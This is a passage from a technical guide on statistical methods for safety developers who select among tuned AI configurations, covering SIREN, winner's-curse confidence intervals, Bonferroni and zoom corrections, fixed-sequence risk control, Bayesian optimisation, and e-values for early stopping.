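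The formal guarantees are too weak for scores near 100%. For k submissions and n items, the Ladder's error bound is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, the bound for 200 submissions and 10,000 items is about 11 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate in the example. The reusable holdout needs tens of thousands of items to be accurate to within 1 point. The methods usually do better than their bounds, but a safety developer can rely more on a final set that stays unused until the search is over.

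Judge error and drift affect both methods. The reusable holdout does not detect a judge's blind spot that inflates the selection and held-out scores equally. If the judge changes between grading the selection set and the held-out set, the method treats the resulting difference as overfitting. The Ladder never lowers its published best score, so a high score from a temporarily lenient judge stays at the top.

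### SIREN

A single split depends on which items happen to land in which half. Zhang and colleagues reduce that dependence by repeating the split, in a method they call SIREN:

1. The search ends, and the developer freezes a shortlist of configurations.
2. Every configuration on the shortlist answers a pool of items that the search never used.
3. The software splits the pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
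4. Scores from the scoring half give each configuration a weight, proportional to exp(score/τ).
5. The software averages the scores from the evaluation half with these weights.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
7. A bootstrap gives the confidence interval. It estimates how much each item contributed to the result, both through the evaluation scores and through the weights, and then reweights the items at random 2,000 times.

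Step 4 uses soft selection, in which every configuration keeps some weight. With hard selection, where the software picks only the top scorer in each split, a tiny change in the scores could switch the winner, and the bootstrap would miss that source of variation. In simulations with two configurations, the 95% intervals from hard selection contained their target only 89.8% of the time at the worst gap in quality between the two. With soft selection, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

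The main tests used eleven open-weight models, two prompt-tuning tools, four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, and mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows how many percentage points each reported score was above a reference value, averaged over models and budgets.

| Subject and tuning tool | Winner's score on the same data | One split, top scorer | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
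| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | −0.20 |

In 167 of 176 cases, SIREN also correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt, compared with 109 cases for the winner's own score.

These results favor SIREN because they compare it with the value of its own soft rule, computed from a very large number of random splits of the same scores. A developer who deploys the single top scorer follows a different rule. The two rules differ greatly here because the experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, a configuration that scores 98% gets only 3% more weight than one that scores 95%, so the result is close to a plain average over the shortlist. In the running example, SIREN would report about 95.0%, although the winner's true score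 averages 96.0%. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points in the table therefore probably reflects that the top scorer really is better than the rest of the shortlist. With τ = 0.01, the configuration at 98% would get twenty times the weight of the one at 95%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules differ, and they tested the difference. On law questions with one 8-billion-parameter model, they reran the tuning ten times and scored the results on separate items. The returned top scorers averaged 35.2% and the soft rule averaged 34.4%. They also compared each method's estimate with that method's own target, and the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. This second comparison can't show the winner's curse, because it redraws items from the same table of scores and treats a configuration's average in that table as its true score.

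Better evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation in which all configurations were equally good, so the soft and hard rules had the same target. With 50 configurations and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

SIREN suits a developer who wants to know how well a tuning procedure works at different budgets. A fresh test measures the safety of one chosen configuration more directly. SIREN's interval covers only variation between items, so if the judge consistently misses some kinds of failure, the estimate shifts but the interval doesn't widen. Drift also breaks SIREN's assumption of a frozen shortlist, because a provider's update changes the configurations in it.

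### Intervals without fresh items

Sometimes the developer has no fresh items and has to correct the winner's score using only the data used to select it. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey do this by considering how the score would vary across repetitions of the evaluation in which the same configuration wins.

With independent normal errors, the winner's score must lie above the runner-up's. Its distribution is therefore a normal curve centred on the true score f and cut off below the runner-up's score L. The chance of a score of at least y is

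P(score ≥ y | it wins) = Φ((f − y)/SE)/Φ((f − L)/SE)

The 95% interval contains every f for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%, and the corrected estimate is the f that makes it 50%. The table shows the results for a winner with a score of 98.4% and a standard error of 1.54 points. The ordinary interval runs from 95.4% to 100%.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% conditional interval |
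|---|---|---|
| 93.4% | 98.4% | 95.3% to 100% |
| 96.4% | 98.2% | 93.5% to 100% |
| 97.4% | 97.3% | 89.4% to 100% |
| 97.9% | 95.5% | 80.8% to 100% |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but when the runner-up is only half a point behind (one item in 200), the interval reaches down to 80.8%. A configuration that bad would rarely win, but if it did, its margin would probably be small, as it was here, so the data can't rule it out. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

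Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method limits how wide the interval can get. It allots a small part of the permitted error to intervals that cover all twenty configurations at once, then also conditions on the winner's true score lying inside its interval. If that part is 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, the lower end in the example can't fall below about 92.8%. However, the interval for a clear winner stays slightly wider than the ordinary one. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too conservative in their simulations.

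A much older approach is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the twenty configurations an interval with a twentieth of the permitted error. At least 95% of the time, all twenty intervals contain their true scores, so the winner's interval does too. In the example, the winner's interval runs from 93.7% to 100%, no matter how close the other configurations' scores were.

Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" starts from the same idea but allots most of the allowed error to configurations that could plausibly have won. If all but three of the twenty are far behind, the lower end approaches 94.7%, the value for a pool of three. If all but the winner are far behind, it approaches the ordinary 95.4%. In its simple form, though, the method gives the same lower end as Bonferroni unless some configuration trails the winner by more than 18.6 points, four times the Bonferroni margin. In a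 pool of similar prompts, it therefore improves on Bonferroni only if the developer knows how the errors correlate and uses that information.

Corrections of this kind can support as strong a claim as a small fresh test. Suppose the winner fails four of its 200 selection items. Using exact binomial limits and correcting for twenty configurations, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the winner's failure rate is below 6.6%. A fresh test of 200 items, with a typical eight failures, gives a limit of 7.1%. The fresh test gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but it needs more items to support a stronger claim, such as 1,000 items with 41 failures, which give a limit of 5.3%.

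The conditional and hybrid intervals assume normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, which is doubtful for a winner with only three or four failures. The zoom correction can work with other error distributions, but it still needs a valid bound on the size of the errors. All of these methods also assume that scores centre on the true values, and judge error violates that assumption. Drift during the search violates it for some configurations but not others, so a correction based only on the noise variance will be too small.

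### Which correction suits which goal

Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments, mainly with two options, and found that the best one depends on what the decision maker needs. To minimize regret, they recommend choosing the option with the highest raw score on all the data, since splitting the data or adding noise makes the choice worse. To predict how the chosen option will perform, they recommend cross-fitting when the options are similar or moderately different. Cross-fitting chooses on one half of the data and scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. A bootstrap correction was better for estimating the highest true value among the options when they differed moderately. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score was best for both estimates.

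Their scale expresses differences in units of the standard deviation of a single outcome. At a pass rate of 95%, one standard deviation is 22 percentage points, so even their "small" difference of 0.2 is more than 4 points. Most configurations of one system differ by less than that, which favours cross-fitting. However, a different configuration may win in each half, and the average then describes neither of them.

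Reducing bias can also make an estimate noisier. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate may vary so much that a developer can no longer tell whether the winner beats the current system. These corrections cannot detect a judge that favours one option or a system that changed between tests, because they all reuse the recorded scores.

### Selection with a guaranteed error rate

Many release decisions need only an assurance that the failure rate is within a limit. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, set out a framework for this, which builds on the "learn then test" method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each configuration, the hypothesis to reject is that its true failure rate exceeds the limit. The developer releases only a configuration for which the data reject that hypothesis, and the aim is

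P(released configuration's true failure rate ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted chance of error, for example 5%.

The evidence takes the form of a p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. With a limit of 2% and 500 items, four failures give a p-value of 2.8% and five give 6.5%, so a single configuration passes with at most four. A general formula from Hoeffding's inequality is common in this literature:

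p = exp(−2n × (limit − observed rate)²)

The Hoeffding p-value applies when the observed failure rate is below the limit, and it is far too weak when failure rates are low. With a 2% limit, even no failures in 500 items gives a p-value of 0.67, and a configuration that never fails would need 3,745 items to pass at the 5% level. The exact binomial calculation, which Farzaneh and Simeone recommend for pass-or-fail outcomes, requires 149.

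With twenty candidates, the developer has to correct for testing many hypotheses. Bonferroni's rule requires a p-value of at most 0.25%, which allows at most one failure in 500. A configuration with a true failure rate of 1% then passes 4% of the time.

A developer who can rank the configurations using other data can use fixed-sequence testing, which is less strict. It tests the most promising configuration first at the full 5% level, moves on to the next only if that one passes, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. No further correction is necessary, because a false pass can happen only if the first unsafe configuration in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A configuration with a true failure rate of 1% now passes 44% of the time if it comes first, and about 79% of the time with 1,000 items. But if a poor configuration is ranked first and does not pass, testing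 ends with nothing certified.

Once several configurations have passed, the developer may choose among them by any criterion, such as the fewest wrong refusals, without weakening the guarantee. This would not hold under the false discovery rate, a looser standard that the monograph also covers. That standard limits only the average share of unsafe configurations among those that pass, so a developer who releases only the most useful one could easily pick an unsafe one.

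### Bayesian optimisation proposes, fresh data decide

Bayesian optimisation can supply the ranking. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, use one set of data for the search and a separate calibration set for the tests. They first calculate the highest failure rate that could still pass. For a limit of 5%, 5,000 calibration items and a permitted error of 10%, Hoeffding's formula puts it at 3.5%. (An exact binomial test would allow about 4.6%.)

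The search then concentrates on configurations whose measured rates are near that value, allowing for noise in the search data. It keeps those with the best trade-offs between the limited quantity and the one to optimise, and ranks them by their p-values on the search data. The developer then applies fixed-sequence testing to them on the calibration set and releases the best of those that pass.

Separating selection from the final test protects the guarantee from most of the problems in earlier sections. A lucky incumbent, a wrong length scale or an overused selection set can result in poor candidates reaching the final test, but these problems can't raise an unsafe candidate's chance of passing above the permitted error rate.

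The method was tested on fairness, robustness, image generation and the pruning of a language model. With small search budgets, it did better than other ways of proposing candidates in almost every comparison. In a separate check, 50 evaluations were enough to match a grid of more than 6,000 configurations. None of the tests concerned harmful responses. The method aims for configurations that only just meet the limit, because these usually do best on the other objective. A developer who wants the safest system, not just an acceptable one, should set a stricter limit or make safety the objective to optimise.

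### Stopping early and what the guarantee means

An ordinary p-value is invalid if the developer keeps testing until the result looks good, so the developer must fix the number of items in advance. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an alternative, the e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the configuration exceeds the limit.

To test whether a configuration's failure rate is within a 2% limit, the developer can keep a running product, starting at 1 and multiplying by 0.99/0.98 after every pass and by 0.5 after every failure. If the true failure rate is above 2%, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check it after every item and stop once it reaches 20. A configuration that never fails reaches 20 after 296 items, and each failure adds about 68 to the number of passes needed. If the true failure rate is 1%, reaching 20 takes about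 960 items on average.

The 5% limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe system, not the chance that a released system is unsafe. If every candidate in a pool exceeds the limit, at most 5% of repetitions lead to a release, but all of those releases are unsafe. A team that keeps testing new pools on new calibration sets should expect an unsafe system to pass eventually, and should report its failed attempts along with the successful one.

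Both kinds of test also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, so they certify the failure rate that the judge reports, not the true one. If human labels show that the judge catches at least 60% of failures in every candidate, the developer can test against a threshold of 1.2% instead of 2%, because the observed rate is at least 0.6 times the true rate. The permitted error then also has to cover the uncertainty in those labels. Drift breaks the assumption that the calibration items and responses represent real use, so the developer has to rerun the test after an update to the model or its filters.
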